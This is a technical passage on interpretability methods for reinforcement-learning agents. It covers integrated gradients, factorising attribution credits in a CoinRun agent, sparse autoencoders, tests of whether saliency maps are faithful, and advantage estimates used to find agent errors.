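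An activation of zero always gets zero credit, because the formula multiplies by $a_k$. For example, if the agent's prospects are good because no enemy is in view, the enemy channel has zero activation and gets no credit.

The straight path from zero to $a$ is also a choice, since another path between the same endpoints would divide the same total credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several other sets of requirements also lead to integrated gradients, but that each fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

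Shapley values, which average over many paths, can disagree with integrated gradients. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients follow the straight line between these points, where the first input is always the smaller, and so give it all the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

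Layer-wise relevance propagation can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the function. When integrated gradients start from a hidden layer, however, this guarantee covers only $F$, so two agents that behave identically but have different activations in layer 2b can still get different credits.

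### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two activations, one for a coin and one for an enemy, and the value output is

$$F(a_1, a_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a_1) - 0.3\,a_2$$

where ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The first part, which is an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, rises with $a_1$ until $a_1 = 1$ and then stays flat. The enemy simply lowers the output by 0.3 per unit.

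On a frame with $a = (2, 1)$, the output is $1 - 0 - 0.3 = 0.7$. At the baseline it is $1 - 1 - 0 = 0$, so the difference to divide is 0.7.

The gradient at (2, 1) is (0, −0.3), because the output no longer changes with $a_1$. Gradient times activation therefore attributes 0 to the coin and −0.3 to the enemy. An analyst would conclude that nothing in the frame raises its value, even though that value is well above the baseline.

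To compute integrated gradients, we follow the path $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope with respect to $a_1$ is 1 for the first half of the path, where $2\alpha < 1$, and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so the coin gets $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The slope with respect to $a_2$ is always −0.3, so the enemy gets −0.3. The two credits add up to 0.7, as they should.

The integral has no simple formula in a real network, so a program approximates it by averaging the gradient at several points. The CoinRun team used ten, at $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$. In our example, the slope is 1 at the first four points and 0 at the last five. The fifth point, $\alpha = 0.5$, falls on the bend, where standard software sets the slope of ReLU to 0. The average is then 0.4, so the coin gets 0.8 instead of 1, and the credits add up to 0.5 instead of 0.7.

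The ten points include the end of the path but not its start, so they consistently underestimate the credit of any activation whose effect levels off. With a hundred points, the coin's credit would be 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to get within 5% on the networks they studied. They recommend checking that the credits add up to the difference in output, and adding more points if they don't.

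### Compressing the credits

Each frame now has 32,768 credits, too many to read. Adding up the channels at each position would give an ordinary heatmap but lose what the network detected, while adding up the positions in each channel would lose where it was detected. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes matrix factorisation, which groups activations that tend to occur together.

The CoinRun team sampled a few thousand observations, spaced well apart, from the agent's play. They arranged the credits in a matrix $M$ with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each of the 32 channels. With 2,000 observations, that would make about two million rows. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller matrices with

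$$M \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ is a direction, which combines the 32 channels in fixed proportions. Each row of $W$ gives the amount of each direction at one position in one frame. The method does not use information about which positions are next to each other, so it groups channels rather than positions.

Allowing negative numbers in the factorisation could fit the matrix more closely with the same number of directions, but it might describe a frame as a lot of one direction minus a lot of another. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that groups from the non-negative version seem more independent and more meaningful. That article computed new groups for every picture, while the CoinRun team computed one set for thousands of frames so that a direction keeps its meaning throughout an episode.

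Credits can be negative, whereas NMF accepts only non-negative entries. The team therefore split the matrix into two:

$$M = M^+ - M^-$$

Here $M^+$ keeps the positive credits and has zeros elsewhere, and $M^-$ holds the sizes of the negative credits. A row (0.04, −0.01, 0) becomes the rows (0.04, 0, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0). They stacked the two matrices on top of each other and factorised the result, which gives separate amounts $W^+$ and $W^-$ but a single set of directions $H$. Subtracting recovers the signs:

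$$M \approx (W^+ - W^-)H$$

The same coin direction can therefore receive positive credit on one frame and negative credit on another. The team could instead have placed the two matrices side by side, which would have treated a channel's positive and negative credits as separate columns.

### Why factorise credits and not activations?

One can also apply NMF directly to the activations, which are already non-negative. The team tried it on both the activations and the credits, and found that the credits gave more relevant directions.

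Suppose a channel for platform edges has an activation of 5 at 100 positions and changes the value output by 0.0001 at each. A coin channel has an activation of 2 at two positions and adds 0.02 at each. NMF typically minimises squared error, so with few directions available it keeps whatever has the largest sum of squares. The squared activations add up to 2,500 for the edges and 8 for the coin, while the squared credits (the changes in value output) add up to 0.000001 and 0.0008. With only one direction, NMF therefore returns platform edges from the activations and the coin from the credits.

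The real results follow this pattern. The first four of the team's 16 activation-based directions responded to short walls, the velocity squares or the left edge of the screen, long walls, and the left ends of platforms. The four directions from value credits responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right.

These four features come from value credits, so the compression could drop a feature that determines when the agent jumps but hardly affects the predicted outcome. The same procedure works for any of the network's outputs, so factorising the credits for jumping would be a better way to explain jumps.

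With either method, most of the directions were close to a single channel, so NMF was mainly selecting the most important channels and did little to combine them.

### Labelling a direction

A direction is a list of 32 numbers, so the team had to work out what it responds to. They ran the few thousand sampled observations through the network and looked at the patches of the frames where the direction was most active, limiting how many examples could come from the same position to get some variety. They then wrote a label by hand, such as "left edge of box". The usual alternative, generating an image that activates a channel as strongly as possible, produced only featureless clouds of colour in this layer.

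Labels based on a direction's strongest examples can be too narrow. The strongest examples for one direction all contained buzzsaws, but during play the direction often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. The team labelled it "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". A direction that weights buzzsaws only slightly can still have one in every top example, because the small increase from a buzzsaw moves a frame to the top of the ranking.

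A feature's label can also be true in only one part of the frame. The velocity squares are always in the top left corner, so a channel can respond to one thing there and something unrelated elsewhere. To check, the team picked the strongest example for each position and assembled the patches into one picture. For the coin direction, the right half showed coins. The left half was mostly blank, because coins never appear there, but the top left corner showed a white square, which indicates that the character is running right at full speed. The "coin" direction therefore also responds to speed, so altering it may change more than the agent's response to coins.

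### What the interface showed

The team put all of this into an interactive viewer, which draws the credits over the frame in a different colour for each direction, with separate views for positive and negative credits. A reader can step through an episode and see the credits alongside the value output, the policy and the action sampled at each step. The team used the viewer to trace several of the agent's deaths and some brief errors in its value estimates.

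The credits were very sparse. In one illustrative frame, the top ten of about 4,000 position-direction pairs accounted for over 80% of the total absolute credit. The team suspects that the network recognises an object from a small arrangement of pixels, so only one or two positions respond to it. The viewer blurs the credits over neighbouring positions, which makes their strength easier to judge from the coloured area but their location less precise.

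Most credits had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies. Some did not. In the same illustrative frame, the buzzsaw direction had positive credit at one position and negative credit right beside it. The team's best guess is that some cues always occur together in training. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. Suppose the value output ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. Two networks could both achieve this:

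| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the coin | +1 | +3 |
| Effect of the long wall | +1 | −1 |
| Both in view | +2 | +2 |
| Coin alone | +1 | +3 |
| Wall alone | +1 | −1 |

Training does not favor either network, because the coin and the wall never appear separately. In network B, negative credit for the wall correctly describes the computation, but it would be wrong to infer that walls have been bad for the agent. In a level with a long wall and no coin in view, the two networks would respond in opposite ways.

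On unusual frames, the credits became difficult to interpret. When the network briefly mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw, most directions received large amounts of both positive and negative credit. Completeness does not prevent this, because it fixes only the total, and large positive and negative credits can cancel out. A significant part of the credit on such frames also lay outside the chosen directions, and the viewer displays this remainder as an extra "residual" feature. The team has no good explanation for these results, but suggests that the residual may be large because rare frames have little influence on a factorisation that weights every frame equally.

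### Sparse autoencoders

The team's factorisation reduces 32 channels to fewer directions. This works if the layer contains few important features and they lie close to single channels. Many researchers believe that larger networks often store more features than they have units. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes this hypothesis, called superposition, in which each feature has its own direction but a single unit takes part in several unrelated features. A compression method cannot separate these features because it starts with fewer columns than there are features.

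A sparse autoencoder goes the other way. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites the activations $a$ of one layer as a much longer list $z$, and then tries to reconstruct $a$ from it:

$$z = E(a), \qquad \hat{a} = D(z)$$

$E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values in $z$ and multiplies the sum by a constant $\lambda$, which pushes most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ has a direction in the original activation space, and these directions together form the dictionary. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that in robot policies, a quantity such as the gripper's action may be spread over several units of a layer, and the dictionary is large enough to give it its own entry.

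A layer with two units shows how the penalty works. Suppose it stores three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and only the third is present. The activations are (0.71, 0.71). An autoencoder could reconstruct them as 0.71 of the first feature plus 0.71 of the second, with a penalty of 1.42λ, or as one unit of the third, with a penalty of λ. Both reconstructions are accurate, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty, which is also the correct one. This assumes that features are rarely present at the same time. If the first and second features were usually present together in equal amounts, the penalty would likewise favour merging them into one.

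In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, an early application to an agent, DuPlessie studied a small network that outputs action values for Ms. Pac-Man. He expanded the 512 activations of its last hidden layer into 2,048 features. Instead of using a penalty, he kept the 50 largest entries of $z$ and set the rest to zero. One feature was active on about 1% of frames, whenever the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it favored continuing left or turning up over turning back. Only a linear step separates this layer from the output, so each feature's effect on each action value is exactly proportional to its activation, and computing it requires no integral.

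About 80% of the features were never active in 1,000 test games. Of the roughly 400 that remain, 50 are active on each frame, so the average one is active on about 12% of frames. DuPlessie considers features that are active on more than 10% of inputs unlikely to be interpretable, so his readable examples may not be typical.

### An agent that guesses rules

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a task in which they knew what concepts an agent would need. In the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), the agent sees a board of nine objects and moves them one at a time into four buckets. A hidden rule decides whether the game accepts each move. In their version there are only two rules, and both depend on shape alone:

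| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent can learn which rule applies only from whether the game accepts or rejects its moves. Since the rules differ on every shape, one move is enough to tell them apart. A perfect agent guesses, switches if the game rejects the guess, and makes half a mistake per board on average. The trained agent often played this way in the episodes Tan and colleagues examined. It is a six-layer transformer that receives the current board and up to eight previous rounds.

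They froze the agent, saved its activations at the points where it chose an object or a bucket, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. A third term in the training objective rewarded features that a linear function could use to predict the agent's action scores. Like factorising credits instead of activations, this favours features related to the output. The term also makes a close match between features and actions less surprising.

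To score the features, Tan and colleagues took a concept, such as "the agent chose bucket 2", and selected every feature for which the concept applied on at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active. Recall is how often at least one selected feature was active when the concept applied. Group precision is how often the concept applied when at least one selected feature was active.

| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
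|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The features selected for each bucket had perfect recall, but when one of them was active, the agent chose that bucket only about half of the time, because the errors of the individual features accumulate. Suppose four features are all active on the same 80 decisions where the agent chose the bucket, and each is also active on 20 different decisions where it didn't. Each feature is right 80% of the time, but together they are right only half of the time, on 80 of 160 decisions. Perfect recall is also less impressive when there are many features to combine, and this dictionary has thousands.

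Some individual features are more convincing. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle into bucket 1. Those moves succeeded about half of the time, as expected from a guess between two rules. Another was active when the agent put a square into bucket 2, and those moves were consistently correct. These features are evidence that the activations distinguish a guess from a move made once the rule is known, but they do not show that the agent relies on the distinction, because the autoencoder was not used during play and Tan and colleagues compared its features only with recorded decisions.

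### Does a larger dictionary help?

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies robot policies, warns against assuming that an autoencoder will separate a policy's features cleanly. A robot policy produces movements, so a reader can't compare a feature's activity with output words, as they could for a language model. The paper therefore scores each feature against behavioural events extracted from recorded runs without using the autoencoder.

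Research on language models has also returned to matrix factorisation. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) cites several studies in which sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler alternatives when researchers tested the causal effects of features. It proposes semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, a variant of NMF that allows some negative values, and builds each feature from a small group of the network's own units.

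A small convolutional agent may not need a dictionary. The CoinRun factorisation produced directions close to single channels, so it makes sense to inspect such an agent's channels before training an autoencoder.

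## How can we tell whether an attribution is true of the agent?

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the network computes. Researchers have no list of correct attributions to compare it with, so they have to test faithfulness indirectly. A plausible heatmap is not enough evidence, because an attribution method returns an output for any agent on any frame, and a viewer can nearly always read an explanation into a heatmap over a game screen.

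Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims, all of which treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 of which also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experiments. In one of these, the experimenters suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they put an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it.

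Many of the other claims would be hard to test at all. One paper reported that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, shot at a diver because it misunderstood the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues doubt that any experiment could refute a claim about "misunderstanding". They recommend putting claims in a fixed form:

> *X* is salient, so the agent has learned *R*, which results in behaviour *B*.

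*X* is something on the screen, *R* is a representation inside the network, and *B* is something the agent does over many frames. In Breakout, for example, the claim might be that the bricks are salient (*X*), so the agent has learned to identify a partly dug tunnel (*R*) and therefore steers the ball towards it (*B*). An experimenter can check each part of this claim.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

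Most saliency methods alter pixels, whereas claims about agents concern tunnels and enemies. Atrey and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of change:

- A *distortion* alters pixels but nothing in the game. Blurring a patch is usually a change of this kind.
- A *semantics-preserving* change alters the state of the game but keeps the concept under study. Shifting all the bricks in Breakout sideways moves the tunnel, but it is still a tunnel.
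- A *fat-hand* change alters the concept along with the state, often by accident. Teleporting the player to test the effect of its position also changes its distance from every enemy.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests attributions by changing the game state in ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games. An experimenter can set the position of every object, and the game then draws the frame. The paper's reasoning is that if the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, moving the tunnel should also move the bright region on the attribution map. The paper trains actor-critic agents on two games and draws gradient, blur and object maps for each test.

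In Breakout, shifting the bricks to the right strengthened the saliency on the tunnel, and shifting them to the left weakened it. The paddle was on the right, which could have explained the difference, but moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not just its presence.

This is evidence against a general tunnel detector, but the agent may still aim at tunnels. The test compared saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, and an agent could use different cues to aim at a tunnel on the left.

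Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward. Since Amidar is deterministic, it might instead have used the score to tell how far the game had progressed and which move came next. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded reward and saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaging 50 runs. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency, both relative to normal play.

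| Displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number | 0.041 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 |

The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the correlations is statistically significant, although three are significant in their own table. All four are weak, and the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Part of that may come from how they handled deaths, since they froze the reward and set the saliency to zero after the agent died.

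The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing it changed how the agent played. But they did not show how the agent used the score, and they looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or heading for an early death.

Atrey and colleagues watched saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar and had the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player, as one would expect if the agent was tracking them. To test this, they measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer and further away. They report no real relationship between distance and saliency in either test.

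In their appendix, the blur maps showed closer enemies as more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for all five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies, a significant correlation remained for only one, at −0.126. Distance and saliency can be correlated without one causing the other, for example if enemies mostly come close in parts of the maze where the agent is sensitive to everything. The samples for the other four enemies were smaller, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

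Beylier and colleagues later responded to such doubts about saliency maps by measuring how attention develops over training instead of interpreting single maps.

### Randomising the weights

Tests on game states take a lot of work, and each one checks a single claim. Computational tests score a method automatically over thousands of frames. Adebayo and colleagues introduced one such test for image classifiers in 2018. It replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and draws a new attribution map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned. Some of the gradient-based methods they tried failed this test.

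Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran this test on agents that estimate action values in the games Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They compared five methods that alter the frame and observe the output: the blur method, SARFA, occlusion, RISE and LIME. Occlusion slides a plain patch across the frame and records the value of the chosen action. RISE covers random parts of the frame and averages the results. LIME divides the frame into segments, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the outputs.

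Most of the maps changed considerably when Huber and colleagues randomised the network's weights, as they should. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when they randomised the output layer, even though this layer turns the network's features into a choice of action. Using black patches instead of blur made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the weights.

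A short calculation shows why adding up the actions could have this effect. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in the last hidden layer when a patch is blurred, and let $W$ be the output weights. The blur score is then

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W \Delta h \rVert^2$$

If $W$ contains independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $m$ actions, the average score is $\tfrac{1}{2} m \sigma^2 \lVert \Delta h \rVert^2$, so on average the map shows only how much each patch disturbs the hidden layer. If the trained weights also respond to most disturbances, the maps from the trained and random weights will look alike. The score for a single action also depends on the *direction* of the disturbance, and random weights respond to a different direction than the trained weights do.

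LIME failed on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares edges. Huber and colleagues think this is a false alarm, because LIME uses the same segments for every version of the network, so the segment borders produce the same edges each time.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

The most common test of faithfulness uses the map's ranking of pixels by importance. In a *deletion* test, the experimenter removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the output falls. An *insertion* test starts with a hidden frame and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The score is the area under the curve of output against the fraction of pixels removed or restored, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

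Huber and colleagues used only insertion because they felt deletion was too similar to the way these methods produce their maps. They replaced hidden pixels with either black or random noise, then restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, in 1,000 frames from each game. They separately measured the value of the chosen action, which largely reflects how good the situation is, and its *advantage*, which is how much that value exceeds the situation's general value.

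With black as the filler, SARFA did best for advantage in every game except Breakout, where a version of LIME did better. This fits SARFA's purpose of isolating the chosen action. Occlusion did best overall for state value, although versions of LIME beat it in Breakout and Space Invaders. Huber and colleagues never saw SARFA highlight the score, though the other methods regularly did. Someone using only SARFA on a value-estimating agent could therefore miss the kind of cue that mattered in Amidar.

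These rankings depended heavily on the filler. The table shows insertion scores for the value output in Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better.

| Map | Tested with black filler | Tested with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The same method is far better than chance in one column and worse than chance in the other, depending on the colour of its patches. SARFA showed a similar reversal between black patches and blur. With random noise as the filler, no method in the main comparison beat random maps on advantage in Frostbite or Space Invaders.

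Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 parameter settings and used the insertion test itself, on ten frames, to choose among them. This also gave the methods an advantage, but none did well on all four versions of the test.

### Newer benchmarks

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reached a different ranking. It covers Breakout, Pong and four games in which the agent receives a list of numbers. The benchmark sets an agent's inputs to zero in order of importance and records how often the agent still chooses the same action. When the *least* important pixels in Breakout were set to zero first, gradient-based methods scored between 0.63 and 0.66, the blur method 0.39 and SARFA 0.27. In Pong, all five methods scored between 0.15 and 0.17, so the test barely separated them.

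Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are more faithful than those that alter the frame, but one detail of the scoring favours this result. Some methods give negative credit, and it is unclear whether a large negative value should count as important, so the benchmark ranks inputs both ways and keeps the better score. SARFA and the blur method give only positive credit, so their two rankings are identical and they don't benefit from this choice.

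For the games with numerical inputs, Xiong and colleagues propose TabularSHAP, which trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then computes Shapley values for the trees. It did best in seven of the eight comparisons in which inputs were set to zero. TabularSHAP does not use the internals of the agent's network, so its success suggests that a method can do well on this test by finding inputs that *predict* the action, whether or not the network combines them as the trees do.

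Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments, using both deletion and insertion tests, and the two tests often disagreed. In Seaquest, SARFA had the second-best deletion score of the six methods, at 7.6, but the second-worst insertion score, at 8.7. VisionMask scored 6.4 on deletion and 34.3 on insertion.

Both of SARFA's scores can be correct. Deletion measures whether the highlighted pixels are necessary for the action, and insertion measures whether they are sufficient. If an agent fires only when it sees both a shark and a clear path, a map that highlights just the shark will pass deletion and fail insertion. If either of two cues is enough for the agent to act, a map that highlights just one will pass insertion and fail deletion.

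### Frames the agent never meets

All these tests run the network on altered frames. Training shapes a network's outputs on frames that occur in play, but puts little constraint on its outputs for others, such as a frame half covered in black pixels. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a completely hidden frame than to the original.

A CoinRun agent might mistake black patches for chasms. It would then jump when a stretch of floor was covered with black, so an occlusion map made this way would mark that floor as important for walking. A deletion test that also used black as the filler would cover the same floor, make the agent jump again, and give the map a high score. The score would accurately reflect the agent's response to black patches, but the agent's reason for walking may have nothing to do with that stretch of floor. The reversal in Ms.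 Pac-Man is what one would expect if maps and tests share this kind of error.

Image classifiers have the same problem. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) argues that the distribution shift caused by altering pixels makes their deletion and insertion scores unreliable, and that these scores often rate poor maps as superior. *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes a measure designed to withstand this shift. The paper tests measures by adding random errors to an attribution method in controlled steps and checking whether each measure ranks the resulting versions by how much error was added. Its own measure did so more consistently than existing ones on images, time series and text. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) checks four measures on a transparent model, for which the correct attribution is known. Neither test gives us the correct attribution for a trained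 agent, but a measure that fails one of them is hard to trust on an agent.

Changing the game state avoids impossible images, because the game draws the frame, but it can still produce situations that the agent has never met. In Amidar, the score does not normally start at 3,000 and count down, so the agent's poor play in that test could partly be a reaction to the unfamiliar score. The method also needs a simulator that can be edited, and Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would work poorly on agents with memory.

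### Should an explanation preserve actions or reward?

Deletion and insertion usually measure the action, or a score for it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong standard. Training rewards an agent for results, and different actions can have the same result. For example, a car that steers left by 0.12 avoids a collision just as well as one that steers left by 0.15. They argue that if an explanation has to reproduce the exact number, it will include details that do not matter to the task.

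Like VisionMask, their method trains a network to draw a mask $m$ over the frame $x$, but the mask has to preserve the reward instead of the action. The agent takes action $a$ on the full frame and $\tilde a$ on the masked frame, and training maximises

$$J = -\left(R(x,a) - R(x,\tilde a)\right)^2 - \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for large masks. The environment does not supply a gradient of the reward, so the mask network has to learn by reinforcement learning too.

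Yang and colleagues compared reward matching with an action-matching method in Duckietown, a driving simulator whose road has a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle. Action matching highlighted all three lines, while reward matching mostly highlighted only the right-hand white line. They then removed the lines one at a time and let the agent drive. Its return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line, and fell sharply without the right line. Reward matching had therefore better identified what the agent needed to keep performing well.

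They then called the attention to the yellow line "fake", but this does not follow. In another experiment, masked frames reproduced the agent's actions less accurately without the yellow line, and more accurately when the road had two extra yellow lines. The line therefore seems to carry information about the exact steering angle, even if small errors in the angle do not reduce the agent's return. The arrow on the road sign likewise deserves credit for the vehicle's turn but not for its return.

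Yang and colleagues also retrained the agent on roads with no yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted yellow lines. They take this as further proof of error, since the agent could not have learned to use them. But a network that has learned to follow white lines may well react to a yellow one, and an accurate attribution would then highlight it.

Another of their arguments compares two agents that both move right on the same frame, one to catch a ball and the other to avoid a different ball. They expect action matching to give both agents the same explanation, but the explanations can differ because the method runs each agent's own network. For example, hiding the ball that the first agent is trying to catch should change that agent's action but not the second agent's.

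Preserving reward has its own blind spots:

- **Rare rewards.** In Pong, only 1.36% of steps brought a non-zero reward. On most other steps any action earns zero, so every mask matches the reward perfectly and the size penalty favours an empty one. Yang and colleagues report sensible maps for such games and offer a version that compares rewards over several steps, but someone has to choose how many.
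- **Habits that cost nothing.** A CoinRun character that hesitates before every wall still gets the full reward for the coin. An explanation that preserves only the reward can leave out whatever makes it hesitate.
- **Predicting the agent.** Yang and colleagues acknowledge that action matching helps people predict what an agent will do next. A pedestrian in front of a car may care about the exact steering angle.

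The choice of standard also made little difference in some games. When agents saw only masked frames, their average return in Enduro was 2,802 with reward matching and 2,755 with action matching. In Space Invaders, the averages were 738 and 740. Masks from the blur method gave 1,741 in Enduro and 563 in Space Invaders.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related test that works with any attribution. It removes the features that the attribution ranks highest and measures how much the agent's performance falls. This comes closer to showing what governs behaviour over an episode, but, as in any deletion test, the altered frames are unfamiliar to the agent.

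### What passing a test leaves unproved

A useless map can easily pass some tests. In all six of Zuo and colleagues' environments, RISE's maps were the most stable, changing least when the frame changed slightly. But they also spread credit almost evenly over the whole screen, and a completely uniform map would have been perfectly stable. The tests above are more demanding, but each supports only a limited conclusion.

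| Test | What a clear failure rules out | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | That the map reflects what the network learned | That it highlights the right things, since a wrong map can also depend on the weights |
| Delete the top-ranked pixels | That the output depends on them, for this filler | That the agent reacted to the missing object and not to the filler |
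| Insert the top-ranked pixels | That they are enough to restore the output | That the agent relies on them when the rest of the frame is visible |
| Change the game state | The particular claim under test | That no other explanation predicts the same response |
| Compare returns on masked frames | That the visible features are enough for the agent to perform well | That they determine its exact actions, or would still be enough in other levels |

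Suppose an attribution map suggests that a CoinRun agent jumps because of a buzzsaw. A convincing test would remove the buzzsaw from the level itself and check whether the probability of jumping falls, then put the buzzsaw two tiles further on and check whether the jump moves with it. Another test is to alter the suspected feature inside the network, which leaves the picture unchanged.

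## Can attribution explain why an agent failed?

The fully trained CoinRun agent failed about 1 level in 200. The CoinRun team replayed some of these levels in their viewer and could usually work out what had gone wrong. They published three of these failures. They also searched for moments when the agent's value estimate was wrong.

### Three failed levels

In one level, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The agent kept steering right, and by the time the buzzsaw came back into view, the character could no longer avoid it. The network has no memory, so it had no information about where the buzzsaw was while the enemy covered it.

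In another failure, the agent pressed "down" while the character was on a box, and the character stepped off onto an enemy. The team interpreted this as an attempt to delay a jump. In CoinRun, pressing "up" makes the character jump only after the next action that is not "up", and pressing "down" immediately after "up" cancels the jump. But "down" also makes the character step off a box.

In the remaining level, the character jumped towards a platform that slid below the frame during the jump. With the platform out of view, the agent did not steer far enough right to land on it.

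In two of these levels, the agent probably failed because something was missing from the frame, and attribution is poorly suited to finding such causes. An inactive feature gets zero credit, so a frame with a covered buzzsaw has much the same credits as a frame with no buzzsaw. An analyst has to step through the whole episode to notice that the buzzsaw's credit disappears and later returns.

The team also found that an unlucky draw from the policy often contributed to a failure, and no attribution can explain why the agent drew that action.

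### Advantage estimates as a search tool

A failed level is easy to spot, but many errors do not cost the agent the level. To find more of them, the team used generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed for training agents. GAE estimates an action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour from surprises in the value output $V$. The surprise at step $t$ is

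$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

If the value output falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and there is no reward, the surprise is about −0.05.

One way to estimate the advantage is to add up the discounted rewards of the next $k$ steps, use the value output for everything after that, and subtract the value output at the start. The intermediate values cancel, so this equals $\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\delta_{t+k-1}$. GAE averages these estimates over every $k$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, and the average simplifies to

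$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$, GAE extends only one step ahead. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the return the agent went on to collect minus the value output. The CoinRun team kept their training settings, $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so the weight of a surprise halves for about every 13 steps it lies in the future. An unusually high or low estimate means that either something unexpected happened or the value output was wrong.

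Suppose the value output jumps from 0.95 to 0.98 on frame $n$ and returns to 0.95 on the next frame. The extra 0.03 adds $0.999 \times 0.03 = 0.02997$ to the surprise at step $n-1$ and subtracts 0.03 from the surprise at step $n$. The advantage estimate at step $n$ therefore falls by 0.03. One step earlier, the two surprises nearly cancel:

$$0.02997 - 0.999 \times 0.95 \times 0.03 \approx 0.0015$$

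The filter therefore selects the frame with the spike, which makes a good action look bad. The table compares this case with two real events, assuming there are no other surprises.

| Event | Change at $n-2$ | Change at $n-1$ | Change at $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is 0.03 too high on frame $n$ only | +0.0014 | +0.0015 | −0.030 |
| Value rises by 0.03 on frame $n$ and stays there | +0.028 | +0.030 | 0 |
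| Character dies at step $n$ with the value still at 0.95 | −0.86 | −0.90 | −0.95 |

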